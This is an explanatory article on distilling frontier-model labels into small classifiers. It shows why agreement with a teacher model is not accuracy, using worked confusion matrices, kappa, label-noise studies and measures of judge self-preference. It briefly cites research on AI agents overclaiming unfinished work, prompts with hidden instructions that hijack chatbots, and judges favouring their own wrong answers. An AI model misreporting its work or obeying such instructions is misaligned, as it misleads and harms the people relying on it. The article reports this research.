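# When a classifier and a frontier model disagree: finding out whose verdicts are wrong

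## The problem: a classifier scored against a stronger model's labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, or safe or harmful. Many developers now train small classifiers to imitate a frontier model, one of the most capable general language models available. The frontier model labels thousands of examples, and the developers train a much smaller model on those labels, then test it by counting how often its answers match the frontier model's. This method is cheap and often works, but developers can't tell from the number of matches which model is wrong when the two disagree.

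Suppose a messaging service wants to catch harmful messages. Its engineers have a frontier model label a large set of messages as harmful or safe, train a small classifier on most of them, and hold back 1,000 as a test. The classifier and the frontier model give the same verdict (the label a model gives one item) on 920 of the test messages and differ on the other 80, the disagreement cases. The engineers report 92% accuracy, which assumes that the frontier model was right on all 1,000 test messages. Nobody at the company has read the 80 disagreement cases. The classifier may have got every one of them wrong, or the frontier model may have mistaken banter between friends for threats when the classifier didn't.

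The engineers measured agreement, the share of items on which two sources give the same label. Accuracy is the share of items on which a source gives the correct label. The two are the same only if the reference label, which the score treats as correct, is correct.

The difference matters because frontier models are wrong fairly often on some tasks. Lenz Research asked five frontier models to give each of 1,000 recent claims from users one of five verdicts, from True to False. The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims with usable answers, so at least one model was wrong on each of those claims. Some disagreements were only between True and Mostly True, but on 23% of the claims two models' verdicts were at least two steps apart.

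Errors can also follow a pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) analysed 1.25 million news comments. At least half of the human raters found a comment toxic in 7.6% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22.3%. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27.1% of a smaller sample. Much of the excess came from the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A classifier trained on such labels would probably learn to make the same errors, and a test with labels from the same source would count them as correct.

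### How a small model learns from a large one

Training a small model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. For each message, the small model estimates the probability that the message is harmful. The training program compares this probability with the frontier model's label, computes a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and adjusts the small model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of adjustments, the small model's outputs come to resemble the labels. The penalty is computed the same way whether or not the label is correct, so the small model learns from wrong labels just as it does from right ones. Scattered mistakes can partly cancel out over a large training set, which is one way the small model can end up better than the frontier model, but consistent mistakes don't cancel out.

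*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter built at a typical scale. Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), labelled roughly 97,000 prompts in about eight hours. The team then trained much smaller models on those labels, from about 4 million to half a billion parameters. Llama Guard is a specialist model, not a frontier model, but the procedure is the same with either.

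People usually use a classifier in place of a stronger model to save money. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, would cost about $46 million even at the rates of Google's Gemini Flash, so it uses classifiers trained on a labelled subset. Running costs matter too. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, describes a system for home-care agencies that makes up to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, one per caregiver, whenever an agency has a shift to fill. The original model cost $1.90 to $7.70 per thousand decisions, and Wang estimates $0.19 to $0.38 for its distilled replacement. The replacement was also faster, with a median response time of 2.9 seconds, down from 7.1. The difference in speed can be much larger on an ordinary processor, where safety models like Llama Guard need seconds per request and one of the small models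 that Cruz Filho and colleagues trained needed about 24 milliseconds.

Human labels are the obvious alternative, but there are seldom enough of them. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues at TikTok set the cost of a human label for one video at one unit. On that scale, a commercial model's label costs 0.34 to 0.51 units, and a label from a model on the company's own machines costs 0.068. They also say that human annotators are inconsistent and often inaccurate, so people can't be expected to settle every dispute cleanly.

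A developer may even let the stronger model overwrite existing labels. For *Protect* (2025), a set of safety classifiers for companies, the stronger model changed about 21% of the original labels before training, which the paper describes as mainly correcting false alarms. Many of the changes may well have been correct, but overwriting labels this way settles disagreements in the stronger model's favor by default.

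### Who labels, who learns and who judges

Four roles are common in this kind of work. The student is the classifier, and the teacher is the stronger model whose verdicts trained it. A judge is a model used to label items or to decide whether another model's verdict is right. A human rater is a person who labels items, ideally without knowing which model gave which verdict.

The judge is the most recent of the four. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of using language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, because human grading of chatbot answers was slow and expensive. They found that GPT-4, then the strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. They also noticed that GPT-4 favoured its own answers somewhat more than human graders did, a tendency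 now called self-preference bias, but they had too little data to be sure.

These names describe roles, and one model can fill two of them. In the messaging example, the frontier model is both the teacher and the judge whose labels fill the answer key. This arrangement is probably the most common, since the labels already exist. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) is close to the extreme case. Khan and L had one model, Qwen3.8-27B, write test questions around intended answers and then answer them afresh, and they discarded every question where the new answer differed from the intended one. They acknowledge that the resulting tests measure agreement with Qwen, not human ground truth. Their filter removes questions that are hard but valid, and it cannot remove an error that Qwen makes both times. As a check, they had a model from a different family relabel every test item.

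Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their teacher away from the test set altogether, and what they found shows why one would bother. Their 6,361 test prompts carry labels from existing safety benchmarks, so the test could expose the teacher's mistakes along with the students'. Llama Guard let through 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a student with less than a hundredth of its parameters, let through 1,319, though it also raised more false alarms, 62 against 29 on the 600 harmless prompts. Had Llama Guard written the answer key, every harmful prompt that the student caught and the teacher missed would have gone down as a mistake by the student. (The benchmark labels have a weakness of their own. The team translated them from other category schemes and did not check the result against human judgement.)

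A developer who wants to investigate the disagreements may show the teacher both verdicts and ask which is right, but the teacher is then judging its own verdict. Using a different frontier model as judge avoids that conflict of interest, but the score then depends on which judge is chosen. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small distilled models, one reported agreement figure fell when a third judge model was added to the first two, although the models under test had not become any worse. Judges from different companies are not fully independent either. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) uses models from three vendors and acknowledges that this reduces but does not remove the risk of shared training data.

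The remaining option is to have humans grade the decisions. Wang gave a professional scheduler 192 of the home-care decisions, including all 77 on which the student and teacher had disagreed, without revealing which model had made which decision.

### The 80 disagreements in a table

A confusion matrix shows the kinds of disagreement that a single percentage leaves out. It counts how often each classifier verdict occurred with each reference label. Suppose the frontier model labelled 100 of the 1,000 test messages harmful, and the 80 disagreements split as follows.

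| | Frontier model: harmful | Frontier model: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: harmful | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Student: safe | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

With the frontier model's labels as the reference, the 70 are true positives, the 50 are false positives (false alarms), the 30 are false negatives (misses) and the 850 are true negatives. Four rates follow from these counts:

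- Precision is the share of the student's flags that are correct: 70 of 120, or 58%.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the student flags: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe messages that the student flags: 50 of 900, or 5.6%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of harmful messages that the student lets through: 30 of 100, or 30%.

So a classifier that agrees with the stronger model on 92% of messages may still miss three in ten of the harmful ones. This can happen when harmful messages are rare, because the safe ones dominate the total. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two safety judges agreed on 361 of 400 chatbot responses, or 90%. Yet of the 62 responses that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, the other judge passed 26 as safe, a false-negative rate of 42% if Llama Guard is the reference. A classifier can also have high precision but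 low recall. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial decision model on 116 prompts, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a chatbot. Everything the model flagged was a real attack, but it missed half of the attacks.

All four names depend on whose labels serve as the reference. If the student's verdicts were correct, the 50 false alarms would be the frontier model's misses, and the 30 misses would be its false alarms. The same table would then give the frontier model a precision of 70% and a recall of 58%.

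Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected if both sources labelled at random, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, random labelling at the same rates would match on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4% of the messages, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.59.

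A program that answered "safe" to everything would agree with the frontier model on 90% of the messages but have a kappa of 0, which is why researchers often prefer kappa for lopsided data. On the news comments, Haiku's kappa with the human majority was 0.25, and a single human rater's kappa with the majority of the other raters was 0.43. However, kappa treats both sources of labels alike, so it doesn't correct for wrong reference labels or show which source erred.

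### Copying, being right, and winning the disputes

People tend to use the 92% score to answer three separate questions: whether the classifier reproduces the stronger model's labels, whether the classifier is right, and which of the two is right more often.

*Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as the probability that the student classifier's top label matches its teacher model's, and adds that it "measures imitation, not correctness". The paper's best student, which sorts requests to an AI system into 60 kinds of task, matched its teacher on 155 of 200 test examples (77.5%). On another set of 300 examples, which did have human labels, the version in use matched the teacher 39% of the time and the human label only 19%. The wording of those examples probably differed from the student's training data, so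 the gap between the two figures matters more here than their low level.

A student model that copies its teacher well can even copy the teacher's errors unchanged. The chess project *CHSM8* (2026) distilled a 31-billion-parameter model into a 1-billion-parameter model that describes how a player played a game. The student reproduced the teacher's descriptions slightly better than a second run of the teacher did. Checks contradicted 4.7% of the teacher's labels and 4.5% of the student's.

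Measuring the student's accuracy requires labels from a source other than the teacher, even for cases where the two agree, since both can be wrong. Finding out which of them is more accurate takes fewer labels, because only the disagreements matter. When they agree on a yes-or-no label, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If they disagreed on 80 of 1,000 messages, and human raters sided with the student on 50 of those and with the teacher on 30, the student would be right on 20 more messages than the teacher, whatever the correct labels for the other 920.

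Wang's home-care study measured both agreement and accuracy. The student matched the teacher's recorded decisions on 91.3% of 880 cases. Measured against the scheduler's labels, the student's estimated accuracy was 88.8% and the teacher's was 86.6%. On the 77 cases where the two disagreed, the scheduler agreed with the student 48 times and with the teacher 29 times. That lead of 19 cases in 880 accounts for the whole two-point difference in accuracy. All of this rests on one person's judgement. Still, by the scheduler's labels, the teacher was wrong in most of the disagreements, which someone who saw only the 91.3% would have counted as the student's mistakes.

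The engineers with 80 unread messages first need to know how far imperfect labels can push the agreement figure away from accuracy. Before they let any model settle the disputes, they need to know how strongly it favors its own output, and what a frontier model tends to do when asked to recheck its own verdicts. A third model or a panel of models might then reduce the number of messages people need to review. Several human raters judge the rest, and the engineers can use their votes to calculate error rates for both student and teacher and compare them with the findings of earlier reviews of this kind.

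## Why agreement with the frontier model is not accuracy

The gap between agreement and accuracy depends on how often the student and the teacher are wrong, and on whether they are wrong about the same items. It is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no task on which their errors are independent, meaning that the student is equally likely to be wrong whether the teacher is right or wrong.

Let a be the student's accuracy and b the teacher's. Both are right on a share ab of the items, and both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − b). With only two possible labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the items that both get wrong count as agreement too:

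expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A student with 95% accuracy and a teacher with 90% would agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the items. An exact copy of the teacher would agree with it on 100% and be right on 90%. A developer who ranked these two students by agreement would put the copy 14 points ahead, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

If the teacher is 90% accurate, the formula simplifies to 0.10 + 0.80a, so even a perfect student scores only 90%. With a less accurate teacher, the gaps between students' scores are smaller.

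| Student | Agreement with a 90% teacher | Agreement with a 70% teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 70% |
| Right on 95%, independent errors | 86% | 68% |
| Right on 80%, independent errors | 74% | 62% |
| Exact copy of the teacher | 100% | 100% |

When the teacher is 70% accurate, the perfect student and the 80% accurate student differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 points in agreement with the teacher. A test on 200 items could easily miss a difference of 8 points.

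### When the student shares the teacher's mistakes

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A student learns from the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and even models that never trained on each other's output tend to get the same items wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, three models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human labels. Suppose the share of items that the student and teacher both get wrong is higher by c than independence predicts. If their accuracies stay the same, the share they both get right must also be higher by c, so agreement rises by 2c.

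Suppose the engineers with the 1,000 test messages knew that the frontier model was right on 900 of them. At most 900 of the 920 matches could then be correct, so the student must have repeated a mistake on at least 20 messages. The student's own accuracy could still be anywhere from 82% to 98%. If it was wrong in all 80 disagreements, it got 820 messages right, and if it was right in all of them, it got 980. On any yes-or-no task, the student's accuracy can be above or below the teacher's by as much as the share of items on which they disagree.

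Developers also use agreement to choose between versions of a student. Wu and colleagues' best version matched its teacher on only two more of the 200 test examples than an earlier version did. The extra matches could be mistakes the student stopped making or mistakes it learned from the teacher. Wu and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how accurate the student would be in production.

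### A perfect classifier on a rare category

The distortion is worse when a classifier looks for something rare, as most safety classifiers do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A frontier model acting as judge catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the 9,900 safe messages.

| | Really harmful | Really safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Judge: safe | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
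| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge is right on 98.9% of the messages, but a perfect classifier still scores poorly against it. The classifier flags exactly the 100 harmful messages, and the judge agrees on 90 of them, so the classifier's measured precision is 90%. The judge flagged 189 messages, so the classifier's measured recall is 90 of 189, or 48%. A developer would conclude that the classifier misses about half of the harmful messages, but all 99 supposed misses are the judge's false alarms.

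Overall agreement doesn't help much here, because the perfect classifier agrees with the judge on 98.9% of the messages and a program that never flags anything agrees on 98.1%. Even by Cohen's kappa, the perfect classifier scores only 0.62.

This problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 100. The perfect classifier's recall, measured against the judge's labels, would then be about 8%. A student that had learned to repeat the judge's false alarms would score well.

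Unbalanced categories can also make a student model look better than it is. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, a small model that labelled texts by urgency scored 72.4% against reference labels from a panel of judge models, while its teacher scored 67.7%. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 74%, and the student gave that label to the large majority of texts. The rare category, breaking news, had only six examples, and none of the models found them reliably.

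### How a student can be right where its teacher is wrong

Some students really are more accurate than the model that taught them. A frontier model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may label the same message differently on two occasions, and small differences in wording can tip its verdict on messages that mean the same thing. Take a kind of message that the teacher labels correctly 75% of the time, say friends joking about killing each other in a video game. Of 1,000 such messages in the training set, about 750 have the correct label, safe, and 250 have the wrong one. If the student can't tell the two groups apart, it has to give all of them the same probability p of being safe. With the penalty that most classifiers use in training, its average penalty per message is

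−0.75 ln p − 0.25 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.75, so training pushes the student toward that value. A classifier normally outputs the label it rates as more probable, so the student labels every message of this kind safe, which is correct every time even though its teacher was right three times in four.

Now suppose the teacher labels one kind of message correctly only 40% of the time, perhaps threats phrased as friendly advice. The student learns to assign the correct label a probability of 0.40, so it outputs the wrong label every time and does worse than the teacher. More training labels from the same teacher wouldn't help, because most of them would also be wrong.

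For each kind of message, the student always gives the teacher's most common answer. This removes the teacher's random errors on messages it usually gets right, but the student makes the teacher's systematic errors every time. The student is more accurate than the teacher only when the messages the teacher gets right 75% of the time make up more than about 62% of the total, with the rest being messages it gets right 40% of the time. If the split is 80/20, the teacher is right on 68% of messages and the student on 80%. If the split is even, the teacher is right on 57.5% and the student on 50%.

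Researchers have for years seen student models outperform the teachers they learned from. Wang cites the work on born-again networks by Furlanello and colleagues (2018), who trained students of the same design as their teachers, and the work on weak-to-strong generalization by Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) examined how this happens during training. The teacher, Codex, had 175 billion parameters and saw 50 human-labelled examples. It scored 74.51 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when working out the grammatical structure of sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection. A student with 220 million parameters learned from Codex's labels and scored 77.21. Zhao found that the student fitted the teacher's cleaner labels first, and partway through training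 its own answers were better than some of the labels it had yet to learn. Keeping the labels that the student had fitted best, and having a second student relabel the rest, raised the score to 78.64.

### Deliberate errors in the training labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, directly compared scattered and consistent errors. They trained Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters that picks one option from a list, on 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled. With the original labels, Laya scored 86.9% on 1,065 test messages from the same source. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and retrained Laya, leaving the test labels unchanged.

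Replacing 10% of the labels with randomly chosen wrong options lowered the score by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Another run also replaced 20% of the labels, but each wrong label was the option that earlier versions of Laya most often confused with the right one. For example, a block of messages about login trouble was labeled as a block of messages about passwords. These consistent errors lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as the same number of random errors. The gap was even wider for a simple classifier that uses word and letter frequencies. With 40% of its labels wrong, its score fell by 19.5 points when the errors were random and 35.1 when they were consistent.

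In the simple calculation above, mislabeling 20% of the messages would do no harm, because correct labels would still outnumber wrong ones four to one. Laya did lose accuracy, probably because it had only about 78 training messages per answer option, so wrong labels could outnumber correct ones among messages of a particular kind. The results with half the training messages fit this explanation, since random errors in 20% of the labels then lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to work out which options Laya confuses, so they may have overstated the harm from consistent errors.

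A model from a different family also labelled the 1,065 test messages. It disagreed with the reference label on 37 of them, or 3.5%. Laya was wrong by the reference labels on 39.9% of those 37 messages and on 12.2% of the others, so its apparent mistakes were more common where the reference labels were in doubt. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) similarly found that a teacher's labels were much less accurate on items where a student model disagreed with them. Disagreements are therefore a good place to look for teacher errors, but we can't assume that most of them are teacher errors. Of Laya's roughly 140 apparent mistakes, only about 15 fell on the 37 contested messages. On the rest, both larger models gave the same answer and Laya gave another. No people labelled these messages, so both larger models may have been wrong on some of them.

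Random errors cancel out only if training stops in time. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on photographs that people had labelled. In one set, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the data, a model's predictions differed from the labels on 39.5% of the training photographs, close to the share of labels that were wrong. After 40 passes they differed on only 0.6%, because the model had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels. Memorising them also reduced accuracy on new photographs. When Li and colleagues removed the labels their method flagged as wrong and retrained, that accuracy rose by an average of 11.5 points across 22 noisy datasets and models.

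### A benchmark whose errors became the convention

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows how systematic errors can affect a whole field's scores. RVL-CDIP is the standard test for document classifiers, with 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Library staff probably assigned the labels, so the errors are human rather than a language model's, but a classifier learns from both in the same way.

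Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against written criteria, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about. They found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. Of all the pages, 5.2% fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The errors were unevenly spread. Nearly a third of the pages in the letter category had a wrong label, and 84% of those that the reviewers could move to another category were memos.

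The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. The reviewers found errors in 10.8% of the test labels, so a model with that score must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones. Larson and Leach measured this effect on the 1,166 test pages to which the reviewers gave a new category. LayoutLMv3, one of the most accurate document models, was trained on the original labels and gave the old, wrong label on 75.8% of these pages and the corrected one on 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies gave the old label on 56.8% and the corrected one on 34.6%. When Larson and Leach scored the trained models against the corrected test labels, leaving out pages with no single clear answer, most of them gained up to 2.2 points. The two whose scores fell, by 0.2 and 0.3 points, were LayoutLMv3 and Donut, which had the highest scores on the original labels.

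The models had learned some patterns that had little to do with documents. Fifty-four of the test pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online. Most such pages in the collection are labeled "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 as advertisements. Many pages also have an identification code that reflects their place in the archive. When Larson and Leach erased the codes, the image classifiers lost 2 to 4 points on most pages but 12 to 18 points on the pages with no single clear answer. The models had used the codes to guess labels that the page didn't support.

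A test set with the same errors as the training set hides most of the damage those errors do. Retraining LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels raised its score on the RVL-CDIP test set by only 2.7 points, even with the test labels corrected too. On 1,002 pages from other sources, its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because it stopped misclassifying handwritten pages. Larson and Leach also argue that automatic tools for finding label errors work poorly on data like this. These tools look for labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, so they miss consistent errors that the model has learned.

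### Self-agreement as a yardstick

If the teacher's labels vary from run to run, no student can match all of them except by luck. To measure this variation, a developer can send a random sample of the test items back to the teacher with the same prompt and settings, and count how often the new verdict matches the old one. This match rate is the teacher's self-agreement. In Wang's home-care study, the teacher repeated its verdict only 72.7% of the time.

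If the teacher calls a particular message harmful with probability p, two runs on that message agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, calls the probability that two runs differ the flip rate and recommends at least five re-runs for a published ranking. It also recommends reporting how many items ever changed verdict separately from how often the verdict changed on those items. An average flip rate of 10% might mean that verdicts split evenly on a fifth of the items and never change on the rest, or that they change occasionally on every item.

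How often a model agrees with itself varies a great deal between models and tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had honestly reported unfinished work. Opus judged each of 774 inputs eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority for that input 97.7% of the time. Smaller and older models are less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini flipped 13.3% and 13.9% of the time. Setting the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero reduced these rates to 2.8% and 7.9%.

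A teacher can give nearly the same verdicts when a prompt is repeated, yet change many of them when the prompt is reworded. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) ran a judge twice at temperature zero and got the same verdict 93% to 97% of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to about 0.7. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions the same, lowered it to below 0.6.

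Low self-agreement limits a teacher's accuracy. When two runs give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a teacher whose two runs agree on 80% of questions must get at least 10% of its labels wrong on average. High self-agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a teacher can make the same mistake on every run.

Any student that has learned the teacher's most common answer, right or wrong, should match the teacher more often than the teacher matches itself, so a higher match rate doesn't mean the student has surpassed the teacher. The two kinds of message from earlier show why.

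| | Teacher right 75% of the time | Teacher right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's self-agreement | 62.5% | 52% |
| Student's agreement with the teacher | 75% | 60% |
| Student's accuracy | 100% | 0% |

The student beats the teacher's self-agreement on both kinds, and on one of them it is always wrong.

The chess project *CHSM8* is a real example. The teacher read a game's moves and a card of measured facts, such as whether a player had sacrificed a piece, and described how the player played. Ilia Badanin, who ran the project, scored the student by measuring how well its claims matched the teacher's beyond chance, then dividing this by the same figure for a second run of the teacher. The student scored 106%. Badanin attributes this to the student always giving its most probable description, without the random variation between the teacher's runs. But the student's descriptions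 contradicted the facts on the card about as often as the teacher's did.

Badanin then removed every set of descriptions that contained a contradiction, about 20% of the total, and trained the student again on the remaining 2.4 million sets. The student's rate of contradicted descriptions fell to 0.5%, compared with 4.7% for the teacher. The student could do so much better than the teacher only because the cleaning relied on the facts of the game rather than the teacher's opinion.

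The cleaning could remove only the five kinds of false claim that the check could detect. Badanin had also tried a different teacher, Apertus, whose descriptions contradicted the card 18.2% of the time, most often by inventing a sacrifice. Students that learned from both teachers picked up this tendency, and 14% to 19% of their descriptions contradicted the card. Keeping only the Apertus descriptions that passed the same check didn't make the next student measurably more truthful than one taught by the original teacher alone, because Apertus had invented other events that the check didn't cover.

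### Test labels that the teacher never wrote

Most classification labels can't be checked directly, as a claim about a chessboard can, so the developer has to get the test labels from another source. Cruz Filho and colleagues did not use Llama Guard, the teacher of their safety filters, to label the test prompts because otherwise "every reported score would measure agreement with the teacher".

They also used outside knowledge to correct some of the training labels. Llama Guard tended to miss personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 artificial prompts designed to contain it. Two collections consisted entirely of harmful requests, so when Llama Guard had labeled one of these prompts safe, they looked for a better label elsewhere or dropped the prompt. These changes affected fewer than 2,000 of about 75,000 prompts. In a trial with one of the smallest student models, the corrections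 made no clear difference to its scores.

The student DistilBERT correctly blocked or allowed 78.3% of prompts, judged by the independent test labels, compared with 75.6% for Llama Guard. But that lead depends on the mix of prompts. More than 90% of the test prompts were harmful, which favors a model that blocks readily. DistilBERT blocked 10.3% of the harmless prompts and Llama Guard blocked 4.8%. On 10,000 prompts of which only 100 were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 1,050 mistakes by DistilBERT and 500 by Llama Guard. Many of the harmless test prompts were chosen because they looked dangerous, so both models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. Cruz Filho and colleagues don't claim that any student is better than its teacher overall.

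The independent labels also revealed weaknesses that the teacher and its students shared. Llama Guard and the two best students each let through between 23% and 29% of the harmful prompts. On the most balanced part of the test, all three did poorly at recognising harmful advice and non-violent crime. The team attributes this to how it defined those categories, not to model size. If Llama Guard's labels had been the answer key, every harmful prompt that both it and a student let through would have counted as correct.

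## Measuring a judge's preference for its own output

Suppose the engineers with 80 disputed messages ask the frontier model to settle them, and it picks its own verdict on 64. It may have been right about most of those 64, or it may favor its own output. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. It is hard to measure because someone first has to establish which outputs are equally good. Researchers have studied it mostly with written answers, such as chatbot replies and summaries, and only some of their findings apply to one-word verdicts.

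The simplest measure shows a judge its own answer and another model's answer to the same question, with no names attached, and counts the wins:

raw self-preference = share of wins for the judge's own answers − share of wins for the other model's

A judge that picks its own answer on 70 of 100 questions has a self-preference score of 40 points (70% − 30%). But a better model should win more often, whoever judges. If this judge's answers really were better on those 70 questions, a perfect judge would give the same verdicts.

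The measure can also miss a bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so that figure alone doesn't establish an extreme bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, but because they were the weakest of the eight, it still placed them above only 18.8% of its competitors' answers, and the raw measure suggests no bias.

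### Comparing the judge with outside judges

One correction is to ask other models how good the answers are. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three outside models for this, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and treated their combined verdicts as "gold judgments". The DBG score is the difference between the judge and the gold judgments:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − outside judges' win rate for the same answers

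If the judge gives its own answers 70% of the wins and the outside judges give them 65%, the score is 5 points, not 40.

The team tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on general instructions, factual questions and translation from German, with 500 examples of each. They showed every pair of answers in both orders, because many judges favor an answer for its position. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The outside judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 for the one with 14 billion.

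Scores from different pairs of models are hard to compare, however. *Beyond the Surface* treats the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The DBG score is then the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The same bias can produce different scores, depending on how much better the judge's own answer is. With a bias of b = 0.5, a judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50% when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), a score of 12 points. When its own answer is far better (δ = 3), it picks that answer 97% of the time instead of 95%, a score of 2 points.

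The score also depends on the outside judges. On 100 questions, human annotators gave Llama 3.1 70B 63% of the wins over the 8B version, and the outside judges gave it 66%. But the humans and the outside judges picked the same winner on only 74 questions, a kappa of about 0.43. Their disagreements mostly cancelled out in the win rate, so the outside judges are good enough for estimating an average bias, but not for deciding who was right about a particular item.

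Ansari and colleagues applied the same idea to rankings. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it from the average rank given by the seven outside judges. If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the bias is +2. On the clinical questions, the average bias was +1.22 positions, out of a maximum of seven. All eight judges favored their own answers, with biases ranging from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus, with its 99.4% win rate, had a bias of +0.97. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

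Ranks worked better than scores here because some judges grade more strictly than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the judges with physicians, so it's unclear whether the models grading their own answers or the outside judges were more accurate. A judge that disagrees with the other seven may be right, for example if it alone detected a dangerous dose.

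### Justified and harmful self-preference

On tasks with checkable answers, no outside judge is necessary. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct, the team calculated two rates:

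legitimate self-preference = picks of its own correct answer / all picks of its own answer

harmful self-preference = picks of its own wrong answer / all questions where its own answer was wrong

Suppose the judge is right on 160 of 200 such questions and the other model is right on the remaining 40. The judge picks its own answer on 150 of the 160 and on 28 of the 40. Of those 178 picks, 84% were justified, but the judge's rate of harmful self-preference is 28 of 40, or 70%.

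Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. They picked their own answers more often, mainly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a math problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it picked its own 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answers. Having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

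### Bias or incompetence

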